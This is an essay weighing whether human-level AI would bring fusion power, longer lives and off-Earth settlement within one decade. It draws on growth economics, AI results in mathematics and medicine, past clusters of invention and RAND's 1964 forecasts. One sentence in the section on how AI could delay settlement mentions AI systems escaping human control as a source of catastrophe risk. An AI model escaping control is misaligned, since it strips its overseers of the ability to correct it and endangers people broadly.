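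The essay lists cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years among the possible results. Amodei defends the lifespan prediction by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. This is one of the weaker parts of the forecast, because much of the earlier rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, and rich countries have already made that gain.

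Even if AI quickly found a treatment that slows ageing, proving that it works would take twenty years, so the longevity milestone would fall outside the decade after human-level AI.

### Why progress might speed up much less

Three economic objections apply to all these forecasts, and they are not equally damaging.

The first is that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite their estimate that effective research effort grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

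This finding is good evidence against the view that doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of discovery. It is much weaker evidence against the century-in-a-decade argument, which already uses Bloom and colleagues' figures for diminishing returns. Those figures are averages, though, and returns could fall much faster in the fields that fusion or life extension depend on.

A more serious problem is that the slowest essential step can limit a whole project. If three years of a ten-year project consist of waiting that nobody can shorten, AI can speed up only the other seven.

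| How much faster AI does the other seven years' work | Whole project takes | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 10 years | 1 |
| 2 times | 6.5 years | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 3.7 years | 2.7 |
| 100 times | 3.07 years | 3.26 |
| Instantly | 3 years | 3.33 |

If 30% of a project's time cannot be shortened, the whole project can go at most about 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3). In a ten-year project, doing the rest of the work a hundred times as fast instead of ten times as fast saves less than eight months.

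MacAskill and Moorhouse make a milder assumption about laboratories and equipment. In one footnote, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. If physical inputs stay fixed and thinking grows ten-million-fold, total research effort grows by a factor of about 80,000 (ten million to the power of 0.7). On that assumption, more thinking always increases research effort, without limit. If every experiment instead needs a fixed amount of laboratory time, and laboratories can run only twice as many experiments as today, research effort can at most double.

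The real world is somewhere between the two, and where it falls depends on the field. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how far thought can sometimes replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what it produced in one. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories over several decades. No comparable data exists on how children develop in Martian gravity, or on the condition of reactor walls after ten years next to a fusion plasma.

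AI would probably speed up fusion power the most. Much of the work is design, simulation and construction, and AI could help with all of it, although wall materials would still have to be tested under long exposure to neutrons. AI would speed up a Mars programme less, because ships can leave only about every 26 months, however good their designs are.

Planners can sometimes shorten a wait that looked fixed. Covid vaccines reached the public within a year of the first genetic sequence of the virus, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Infections were also so common that Pfizer's trial of more than 43,000 people needed only a few months to record 170 cases. AI might find more shortcuts like these, but testing whether a longevity treatment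 keeps working for decades would still take decades unless researchers found a marker that predicts survival.

The third objection is that people adopt new technology slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other institutions to need similar changes, and expect safety rules to slow adoption further.

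History supports the claim that new technologies are adopted slowly, but the fusion and settlement milestones require only one plant and one community, however slowly others follow. Slow adoption would matter most for the industrial explosion, which needs robots in mines and factories across the economy. A settlement would depend more on that explosion than a first fusion plant would, so slow adoption would delay it more.

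### What economists forecast

Economists expect AI to have much smaller effects than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports a survey of academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% in every group, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-term forecasts.

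The respondents also made forecasts for a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI researchers finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year under these conditions, and the experts as a whole forecast about 4%. The experts expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop.

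At 3.5% a year, an economy grows by 41% in a decade, compared with 28% at 2.5%. In the century-in-a-decade model, the level of technology more than triples in the same time. The rapid scenario already includes most of the abilities that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, so the gap comes from different views about what such AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey, where views on the effects of very capable AI explained more of the disagreement about long-run growth than views on how soon it would arrive.

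Published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put it at 0.5 to 1.3 points. These estimates are mostly for AI that takes over a limited set of existing tasks. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider AI that can replace human labour broadly, and give about even odds that it would cause explosive growth by 2100. Because the estimates cover different kinds of AI, a low one for today's AI can be consistent with a high one for human-level AI.

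The economists' forecasts are good evidence that experts in growth do not expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence about any one milestone. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI. A single fusion plant or Moon base would also barely affect national output. Output can be a poor measure of technological change, too. American farming became much more productive during the twentieth century but shrank to less than 1% of the economy, because people did not want to eat proportionally more.

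In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. A decade falls between these two periods, so the answers do not show whether researchers would expect the milestones to arrive in the same decade.

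### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

AI has begun to speed up some research, so forecasters no longer have to rely entirely on models. Mathematics has changed the most. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months of 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The annual pace was about sixteen times the previous record of four in a year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

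The solutions were also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the results that OpenAI released in October, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to a model. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases. Each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing time. The model made no publishable progress on about nine problems in ten, but at those prices a company can afford many failed attempts.

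Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Some people had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight.

In medicine, the most advanced test case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal within several years. Insilico Medicine (2026), which used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule, announced in September that the first patient had received it in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

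The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). The main measure is how quickly the amount of air patients can forcefully breathe out declines over 52 weeks. Even if every patient enrolled on the first day and the regulator decided on the last, this stage would still take one year instead of the three to four years. AI could therefore make it at most three to four times faster, close to the limit in the example above.

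Insilico has said that it took about 18 months to get from choosing the drug's target to a molecule ready for safety studies. But human testing began around the start of 2022 and will have taken about eight years if approval comes in 2030. Cutting the 18 months to one day would bring the drug to patients less than two years sooner.

Comparing mathematics with medicine supports the view that AI speeds up thinking far more than it speeds up physical tests. A mathematician can check a proof in days or weeks, and a computer can check a formal proof much faster, but testing a drug for chronic disease requires waiting to see how patients respond. Reactors, habitats and closed life-support systems also have to be observed over time.

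But this comparison covers only one drug and one field of mathematics, and the AI used in each was not equally capable. Insilico designed rentosertib with far weaker AI, several years before the 2026 models that solved the mathematics problems. Stronger AI might reduce failures by choosing better targets, or design trials that give an answer sooner. Failure is a large part of the cost of medicine, since only a little over half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 succeed. Rentosertib's timeline is evidence of how long one successful drug would take today, but not of how many more good drugs AI will find.

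Solved mathematical problems may also do less for technology than they appear to. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly, but the improvement is so slight that he did not expect anyone to use it soon. He does expect practical benefits once people, or other AI models, understand and apply the new ideas. That could take years, and none of the solved problems was an obstacle to building a working fusion plant.

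### How AI could delay a settlement or remove the reason for one

Faster research makes settlement easier, but AI could also make people less interested in it or less able to pay for it. Most directly, it could make astronauts unnecessary. Governments send people to the Moon partly because a trained geologist can do in a day what a rover does in weeks. If robots become as skilled as the geologist, they can do the same work without air, food or a journey home. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the first successful missions to other stars need not carry living people, only information and the machinery to start a new civilisation.

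Robots would weaken the case for a base whose main purpose is science or mining. They would not weaken the reasons of people who want to live on Mars for its own sake or who, like Musk, want humanity to survive a disaster on Earth, and they could help those people by building the town before they arrived. AI could therefore make a permanent base less likely but a settlement easier, although the settlers would lack the experience gained from years of running a base.

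AI also competes with space for money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, about sixteen times NASA's annual budget. The two industries hire many of the same engineers and need some of the same electrical equipment. If AI made other investments very profitable, interest rates would probably rise, which would hurt any project that pays off slowly. A dollar that a Mars town will earn in thirty years is worth 41 cents today at 3% interest, and less than 6 cents at 10%. But a world made richer by AI would have more money for projects that earn nothing. SpaceX's plans for data centres in orbit would also give the company a reason to launch Starship often.

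Human-level AI could prevent the other milestones as well as bring them forward, because it could lead to a catastrophe that stops fusion power, longer lives and settlement together. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a burst of new technology to raise the annual risk of global catastrophe for many years, through engineered diseases, larger arsenals or AI systems that escape human control. If the risk were 2% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years would be about 82%, and the estimated probability of each later milestone would have to fall by nearly a fifth.

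Governments could also deliberately slow progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ways to slow an AI-driven surge, including mandatory tests before companies release new models and agreements in which a leading country promises to share the benefits with its rivals. They also suggest that countries could ban the ownership or use of resources beyond Earth, or require approval from the United Nations. These limits could take effect only once rapid AI progress had begun, so they would restrict settlement just when AI had made it easier. They might still allow a small base, since their purpose would be to stop one country or company from taking the most valuable resources.

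A limit on AI alone could instead make a cluster more likely. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2027, the following ten years cover only the early part of the likely date ranges for fusion power and a permanent Moon base. If an agreement delayed it until 2035, the ten years would run to 2045 and cover most of both ranges. Engineers are already working on both projects without human-level AI, so the delay would give them time to catch up. The delay would make much less difference for an off-Earth settlement or a proven longevity treatment, which would probably still need more than ten years after 2035 unless AI shortened the biological research.

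## Whether major inventions have clustered in the past

Nobody can yet observe how human-level AI affects other fields, but economists have debated since the 1930s whether major inventions tend to arrive together. If they do, a cluster in the coming decades would be less surprising. If clusters also come at regular intervals, forecasters could predict the next one.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter started the debate. In *The Analysis of Economic Change*, Schumpeter (1935) defined an innovation as a change in production that nobody could reach by small steps. For example, adding more mail coaches never produces a railway. He thought few business people can pioneer such a change but many can copy it, so each success sets off a swarm of imitators. He linked these swarms to three long waves in the economy, each lasting about fifty years: textiles, iron and steam power from 1787, railways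 from 1842, and electricity and cars from 1897.

In *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, Kuznets (1940) asked why a brilliant entrepreneur should wait for imitators to finish before starting something new in another industry. He also noted that companies were building railways before the railway wave began, and that electricity was well known before its wave. Schumpeter's dates therefore reflect when a technology spread, which can be decades after its invention.

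Schumpeter's swarms consist of many firms copying one breakthrough. A cluster of AI, fusion power and off-Earth settlement would require separate breakthroughs in unrelated fields to arrive together. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, points out that Schumpeter never claimed this happens. The German economist Gerhard Mensch did claim it, in a 1975 book translated as *Stalemate in Technology*. Mensch listed "basic innovations", the kind that create new industries, and found that they bunched in the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. He argued that companies keep selling existing products while profits are good, and risk radical ones only when profits collapse. If he was right, a depression would cause innovation in many fields at once.

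### Problems with lists of inventions

Mensch's result depended on the quality of his list. The economists John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete objected that he had relied on a 1958 collection of case studies, whose compilers did not intend it as a representative sample and were more interested in the inventions themselves than in their first sale.

Experts also disagree about what belongs on such a list. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, combined Mensch's list with two others. The three lists had 461 entries in total (133, 158 and 170) and covered roughly 310 different innovations, so at least half of the innovations appear on only one list. The overlap between the lists overstates how much the experts agree, because the compilers of the two later lists had seen Mensch's.

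The choice of date can also create or remove a cluster. One compiler dates the steamship from its first commercial success, another from its first Atlantic crossing. The gap between an invention and its first sale can be much longer. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, a jet aircraft first flew in 1939, and airline passengers first travelled by jet in 1952. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but companies did not mass-produce it until 1943–44, so a list of inventions would put it in the 1920s and a list of innovations in the 1940s.

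A simple count also gives every entry the same weight. A collection of breakthrough patents that Kleinknecht used includes the zip fastener, which would count as much as the railway. The last years of any list tend to have fewer entries, because compilers cannot yet tell which recent innovations will matter.

### Telling a cluster from chance

Even a perfect list of major inventions would have busy and quiet decades. If inventions arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the number in each decade follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ per decade, the chance of exactly k inventions is λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!. If the average is four, a given decade has an 11% chance of seven or more inventions, and a century has a 69% chance of including at least one such decade. Historians would probably look for a cause, even though the decade was busy only by chance.

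In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. A variance much larger than the mean suggests that the inventions are bunched. The table shows three hypothetical centuries with 40 inventions each.

| Century | Inventions in each decade | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random at a steady rate | 3, 6, 4, 2, 6, 4, 7, 1, 5, 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Bunched | 1, 2, 10, 3, 1, 2, 11, 6, 2, 2 | 4 | 13.8 |
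| Rising steadily | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 6.7 |

For the bunched century, the squared distances from the mean add up to 124. Dividing by nine (one fewer than the number of decades, the usual correction for a small sample) gives a variance of 13.8. Random arrivals at a steady rate would produce a variance that large only about three times in 10,000.

The third century has no bunching, but its variance is well above its mean because the rate keeps rising. The rate also rises in real lists. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) estimated that the number of basic innovations grew by about 1% a year between 1764 and 1976, or roughly ninefold in total. Researchers therefore have to remove the trend before they test for clusters.

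Researchers also have to avoid choosing periods that favor their theory. Kleinknecht found that one of the later lists had 1.76 innovations a year from 1881 to 1901, 0.81 from 1901 to 1927 and 1.44 from 1927 to 1962, and concluded that chance could not explain the differences. But he had set the boundaries by moving the dates of supposed economic waves twelve years earlier. Silverberg objects that this approach can pick out periods that were busy or quiet by chance. In the random century above, the fifth, sixth and seventh decades have 17 inventions in total and the next three have eight, so a researcher who compared those two periods would find that the rate had roughly halved, even though the difference was due to chance.

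Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, avoided most of these problems. They merged the two later lists, counted each innovation once at the earliest date given for it, and allowed for a curved trend. They then compared a Poisson model with one in which the underlying rate also varies randomly. The second model fitted better, so basic innovations have been more clustered than a steady random process would produce.

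The clusters did not recur at fixed intervals, however, and Silverberg and Verspagen found no sign that one burst of innovation set off another. They concluded that economists who attribute long waves in the economy to clusters of innovation had claimed more than the evidence supports.

De Groot and Franses used the same data and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. This is much weaker evidence of a schedule than it seems. They tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years and kept the ones that fitted best. Even then, two of the five were not statistically significant. The 61-year cycle had the strongest support, but the 213 years of data cover only three and a half of them. Their model also assumed that the variance equals the mean once trend and cycles are removed, which makes random bunching look like a pattern.

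A forecaster therefore cannot use the time since the last cluster to argue that another is due in the 2030s. A long boom would not be evidence of an earlier cluster either. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrived at random at a constant average rate, and it still produced waves of 40 to 60 years because companies take decades to replace old machines.

### What patent texts show

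Researchers can use patents to identify breakthroughs without asking experts to name them. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) analysed the text of more than nine million American patents granted between 1840 and 2010 to find those that differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones.

1. They measured how similar each pair of patents was, giving more weight to words that were rare before the earlier patent. "Alternating current" therefore counts for a lot in Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, although thousands of later patents use the phrase.
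2. They added up each patent's similarity to patents from the following ten years, and divided by its similarity to patents from the previous five.
3. They subtracted the average score for the year, to allow for changes in language.
4. They called the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs, and counted how many there were each year per head of population.

The count was high in three periods. The first, from 1870 to 1880, brought the telephone, electric lighting and better railways. The second, from 1920 to 1935, was strongest in chemicals and plastics. The third began in 1985 and was still going when the data ended, with advances in computing, genetics and telecommunications.

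To check their method, Kelly and colleagues scored about 250 famous patents. On average, the method ranked these above 74% of all patents, while counting citations from later patents ranked them above 54%. But it wrongly placed pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. It can also miss inventions that took more than ten years to have an effect, and it may exaggerate the latest wave because software companies began to patent much more.

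The patent waves are good evidence that breakthroughs are unevenly spread over time, because the method does not depend on anyone's opinion of which inventions mattered. They are weaker evidence that breakthroughs cluster within a single decade. The second wave lasted fifteen years and the third at least twenty-five, so two milestones in the same wave could be more than a decade apart.

### The 1880s

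The late nineteenth century is one of the strongest candidates for a cluster because it stands out in both the patent texts and Kleinknecht's lists. SIEPR's *Which revolution is more historic*, an article from a Stanford University economic research institute, names the telephone (1876), the internal combustion engine (1877), the light bulb (1880), and the mechanical calculator and alternating-current motor (both 1888) among the period's breakthroughs. These span twelve years, so no ten-year period contains them all. But the 1880s also brought Thomas Edison's first New York power station in 1882, Karl Benz's petrol car and a cheap way to make aluminium in 1886, and Heinrich Hertz's experiments with radio waves.

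Electricity was a common cause of many of these. Once a company had built generators and laid cables for lighting, it could also sell power for motors and trams, and aluminium smelters needed huge amounts of electricity. Each use made the next one cheaper. Electricity contributed much less to the petrol car, which did not need a power station. Both the car and the electrical machines benefited from cheap steel and more accurate machine tools, which had been improving for decades.

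The inventions of the 1880s took decades to change most people's lives. About half of American homes had electricity by 1925, and about half of families had a car by the late 1920s. The telephone did not reach half of homes until around 1946. Silverberg and Lehnert found that, across the economy, bursts of innovation predicted faster productivity growth 20 to 30 years later.

The slow spread of these inventions gave institutions time to adapt. Governments did not have to write traffic laws, wiring codes and telephone regulations for the whole population in 1890. The worry that several milestones in one decade would overwhelm legislatures depends on how quickly people adopt them. A cluster of inventions that each took forty years to spread would be much easier to manage than one that spread quickly.

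### The 1940s

The 1940s are the better precedent for inventions clustering across different fields. The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in 1942. American companies made about eighty times as much penicillin in 1944 as in 1943. A German V-2 rocket reached space in June 1944, and engineers in Philadelphia finished ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer, at the end of 1945.

War funding was behind all four. The US government spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb project, which built the reactor. The government also organised the mass production of penicillin for wounded soldiers. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and the German army paid for the V-2. A telephone company paid for the transistor, which Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1947, but its inventors benefited from wartime research on materials for radar.

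The war mostly sped up work whose scientific basis already existed. Robert Goddard had launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, Alan Turing had described a general-purpose computing machine in 1936, and chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938. These advances and Fleming's were spread over twelve years, and governments then turned all of them into working technology within about four. The war also held some technologies back. The BBC shut down its new television service in 1939 and did not restart it until 1946.

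Neither the innovation lists nor the patent texts show a peak in the 1940s. De Groot and Franses's combined cycles peak in 1934–1936, and the second wave of breakthrough patents ends in 1935. This may be because these methods count innovations, whereas the 1940s had a few enormous ones. Wartime secrecy may also have contributed. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard applied for a patent on their reactor in 1944, but the government did not grant it until 1955, and Kelly and colleagues count patents by the year they were granted. The case for the 1940s therefore depends on judging these few inventions unusually important, which is reasonable but easier to do in hindsight.

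The table compares how long technologies from both periods took to become common in the United States.

| Technology | First success | Common use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | Half of homes, about 1946 | 70 |
| Electric power | 1882 | Half of homes, about 1925 | 43 |
| Petrol car | 1886 | Half of families, late 1920s | About 40 |
| Nuclear reactor | 1942 | 5% of electricity, about 1974 | 32 |
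| Mass-produced penicillin | 1943–44 | Ordinary medical treatment, about 1946 | 2–3 |
| Rocket that reaches space | 1944 | Ordinary people still do not travel in space | – |
| Electronic computer | 1945 | Half of homes, about 2000 | 55 |

Penicillin spread quickly because doctors could prescribe it without new equipment, and patients recovered within days. Most of the other inventions required networks, power stations or much cheaper versions of the first machine. A longevity drug could spread as fast as penicillin, though proving that it adds decades to life would take far longer. A Moon settlement is more like the electricity network, because all of its infrastructure has to be built.

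### Common causes and unlike fields

If a cluster just means several major innovations in the same decade, clusters are common. Even in the quiet years from 1901 to 1927, the list Kleinknecht tested had about eight basic innovations per decade. But no count of past innovations gives the chance that a particular pair, such as human-level AI and an off-Earth settlement, will arrive in the same decade.

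Inventions clustered in the 1880s and 1940s for different reasons. In the 1880s, electricity was a technology that other inventions could use, so its effects were strongest in fields that needed power. In the 1940s, the Second World War brought money and urgency to medicine, computing, rocketry and nuclear physics at once. Some clusters may have had no single cause. Computing and genetics both advanced rapidly after 1985. Computers helped geneticists analyse DNA, but the method for copying DNA that transformed the field came from chemistry.

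If the test is a first working machine, computing and spaceflight arrived together, because the V-2 reached space about eighteen months before engineers finished ENIAC. Under a test closer to the one for fusion power, the cluster falls in the 1950s instead. Companies sold their first electronic computers in 1951, a British nuclear plant began supplying the public grid in 1956, and the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957.

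Computers became part of ordinary life in a way that human spaceflight did not. Half of American homes had a computer by about 2000, when only a few hundred people had ever been to space. Computers kept getting cheaper, and companies could sell each improvement to more customers. Crewed flights to the Moon depended on government money and stopped in 1972, soon after the United States had won its race with the Soviet Union.

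AI that does research could produce ideas in as many fields as the Second World War did, but wartime governments also paid for the factories, trained the workers and bought the products. An off-Earth settlement would need that kind of support for decades, and neither the 1880s nor the 1940s offers an example of a technology that people kept building for that long without either paying customers or a rival to beat.

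## Past forecasts that placed many breakthroughs in the same few decades

In the 1960s, experts predicted intelligent machines, fusion power, a base on the Moon and people on Mars, all by 2000. Later forecasters made similar claims about 2020 and 2025. All of those dates have passed, so we can compare each prediction with what happened.

### The RAND study of 1964

The best-documented case is RAND's Delphi study, published as *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half worked for RAND or advised it. The others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

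Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel worked like this:

1. Panelists named inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. They came up with 49.
2. They estimated the chance that each invention would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person gave the invention a 50% chance, and took the median of those years.
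3. Gordon and Helmer announced where most people roughly agreed, and asked anyone who disagreed to explain why.
4. Panelists read the majority's view and the dissenters' reasons, then answered again.

Opinions moved closer together, with the range containing the middle half of the answers shrinking by three eighths on a typical repeated question. This agreement doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate, however. The participants also kept changing, and in five of the six panels, between 42% and 53% of them answered only one questionnaire.

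### What the panels expected by 1984 and 2000

Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into short descriptions of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. In the table, exact years are panel medians, while "by 1984" and "by 2000" come from the descriptions.

| Expected development | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | Intelsat's satellites covered the world in 1969 |
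| Simple, cheap and effective contraception | 1970 | Millions of women were taking the pill |
| Transplants and artificial organs in common use | By 1984 | Kidney transplants and pacemakers were routine, but artificial hearts were not |
| Automated libraries and translation | By 1984 | Professionals could search some databases; fluent translation came decades later |
| Permanent lunar base | By 1984 | No |
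| Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | By 1984 | No |
| Fusion power | 1986 | No |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | A chatbot did so on verbal questions in 2023 |
| Some control over regional weather | 1990 | No |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | No, only vaccines for particular diseases |
| Repair of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | Doctors reported a clear success in 2000 |
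| Rocket transport between distant places on Earth | 2000 | No |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | No |

The forecast for gene repair was very good. In April 2000, French doctors reported that gene therapy had given working immune systems to infants born without them. Several of the treated children later developed leukaemia, but the panel had predicted only that the method would be feasible, not that it would be safe or common.

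The successful forecasts were mostly in medicine and communications, though some medical forecasts failed too. Every forecast that required crews to travel beyond the Moon or stay on it failed. In computing, some forecasts were too early and others too late. The automation panel expected electronic newspapers printed in the home to arrive after a machine with an IQ above 150, but people were reading newspapers online in the 1990s, long before any machine could take an IQ test.

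Some items are impossible to score. In the second questionnaire, the science panel gave 1975 for "reliable weather forecasts", but forecasts have improved a little nearly every year, so nobody can name the year they became reliable. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had sometimes asked for the date of something that could only happen gradually.

RAND's own review of the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), is more favorable. It lists artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation among the many predictions that came true. However, it counts anything that had happened by 2020 as correct, even if it came decades late. That is a reasonable way to judge whether the panelists had imagined the right technologies, but the accuracy of a forecast that many breakthroughs will arrive close together depends on the dates.

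The population forecasts were also wrong, although demographers had far more data than space planners. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. It expected about 8 billion in 2100, but Bauman notes that the population had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020. Gordon and Helmer had wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic that growth would slow if it had spent another round or two examining its reasons.

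### From even odds to "virtually certain"

The description of 2000 presents fusion power, high-IQ machines, gene repair and a Mars landing as facts, although the panels' medians represent only even odds.

The panels' answers imply a much lower chance that all the forecasts would come true together. Members of the science, automation and space panels also gave a year by which they were 90% confident an item would arrive, typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% year. Interpolation gives fusion power roughly an 82% chance of arriving by 2000, the high-IQ machine 69%, and gene repair 50%. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them was about 28%. Including a Mars landing would lower it further. Even if the items depended heavily on one another, the chance could not exceed gene repair's 50%.

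These doubts disappeared as the results spread. In 1966 Time magazine reported that 82 scientists had agreed that there would be a lunar base long before 2000 and that people would have landed on Mars. But each panel returned an average of 14 or 15 questionnaires per round, and only 17 of the 82 respondents were physical scientists. The rest included engineers, economists, mathematicians and five writers.

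In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Olaf Helmer (1967) called it "virtually certain" that a permanent colony would exist on the Moon by 2000, and thought competitive fusion power and highly intelligent machines very probable. Three years earlier, he and Gordon had included a ten-person lunar base in their forecast for 1984, but a colony with regular commercial traffic only in their forecast for 2100. Either Helmer had become far more optimistic about settlement or he was using "colony" to mean a base.

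Forecasters in the 1960s expected three of the usual four candidates for a cluster, in some form, by 2000, but were mostly cautious about the fourth, control of ageing. The 1964 study included a life expectancy of over 100 years only in its picture of 2100. Helmer gave control of ageing by 2000 "a good chance" but ranked it below the Moon colony and fusion power. Even the most optimistic experts in Time's article saw no real sign of extending the average lifespan far beyond 70 to 80 years.

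Helmer also expected science to advance ten times as fast by 2000, because the world would have at least five times as many scientists and better instruments and computers would at least double what each scientist could do. His reasoning is an early version of the argument that AI will speed up every field at once.

Helmer's calculation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. If research productivity halves every 13 years, as Bloom and colleagues later estimated for the American economy, it falls to about 17% of its starting level in 33 years. Five times as many scientists would then produce about 14% less progress per year than before. The measured fall in productivity already includes the help scientists got from computers, so applying Helmer's doubling as well would count that help twice.

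The RAND panels in the 1964 study considered each development separately. Helmer saw this gap and wanted future surveys to include questions about how one development would affect the chance of another, either by making it technically easier or by making people want it more. Theodore Gordon later helped develop cross-impact analysis, a method for asking such questions.

### A narrower question about machine intelligence

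The automation panel first considered whether computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer thought the panelists disagreed about what the phrase meant as well as about the future, so in the third questionnaire they instead asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1985 to 2025.

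The final questionnaire specified that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median answer moved to 1990, and the middle half of the answers now ran from 1984 to 2000.

The clearer question produced much more agreement, but the date the panel agreed on was too early. In 2023, 33 years after the final median, the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard IQ test, and it scored 155. The wider range from the third questionnaire had included 2023, but the final range ended more than twenty years earlier.

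The narrower question also had much less to do with human-level AI. Roivainen found that the same chatbot could not work out the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. A machine that passed the panel's test in 1990 might have been equally limited. Yet Gordon and Helmer's description of the year 2000 mentions "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" without giving the definition, so a reader could easily imagine something close to a human mind.

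### Disagreement as wide as the wait

Gordon and Helmer also compared how far away the panelists expected each item to be with how much they disagreed about its date. On average, the middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as the expected wait. The median answer fell about a third of the way through that span.

If the median date was x years away, a quarter of the answers were less than about ⅔x years away, and a quarter were more than about 1⅔x years away. For an item with a median of 2000, which was 36 years away, the middle half of the answers ran from about 1988 to 2024.

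This means that milestones with similar median dates may not arrive close together. Suppose two independent milestones both have a median 36 years away, and the disagreement among experts is a fair measure of the uncertainty. Fitting a lognormal curve to the range above gives only about a 25% chance that they arrive within ten years of each other. If both medians were nine years away, the same method would give about 70%.

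The true uncertainty may be larger than the spread of expert forecasts, because experts who share a mistaken assumption can agree closely and all be wrong. The space panel's dates for the following 15 years had a remarkably narrow spread, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. Though familiar with the timetable, the specialists could not know how long the government would pay for it.

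### How much a crash programme would help

The weapons panel gave separate dates for ordinary funding and for a crash programme, in which a government spends whatever it takes to go faster. For more than half the weapons, panelists thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait. For example, a weapon expected in 1984 with ordinary funding would then arrive by 1974.

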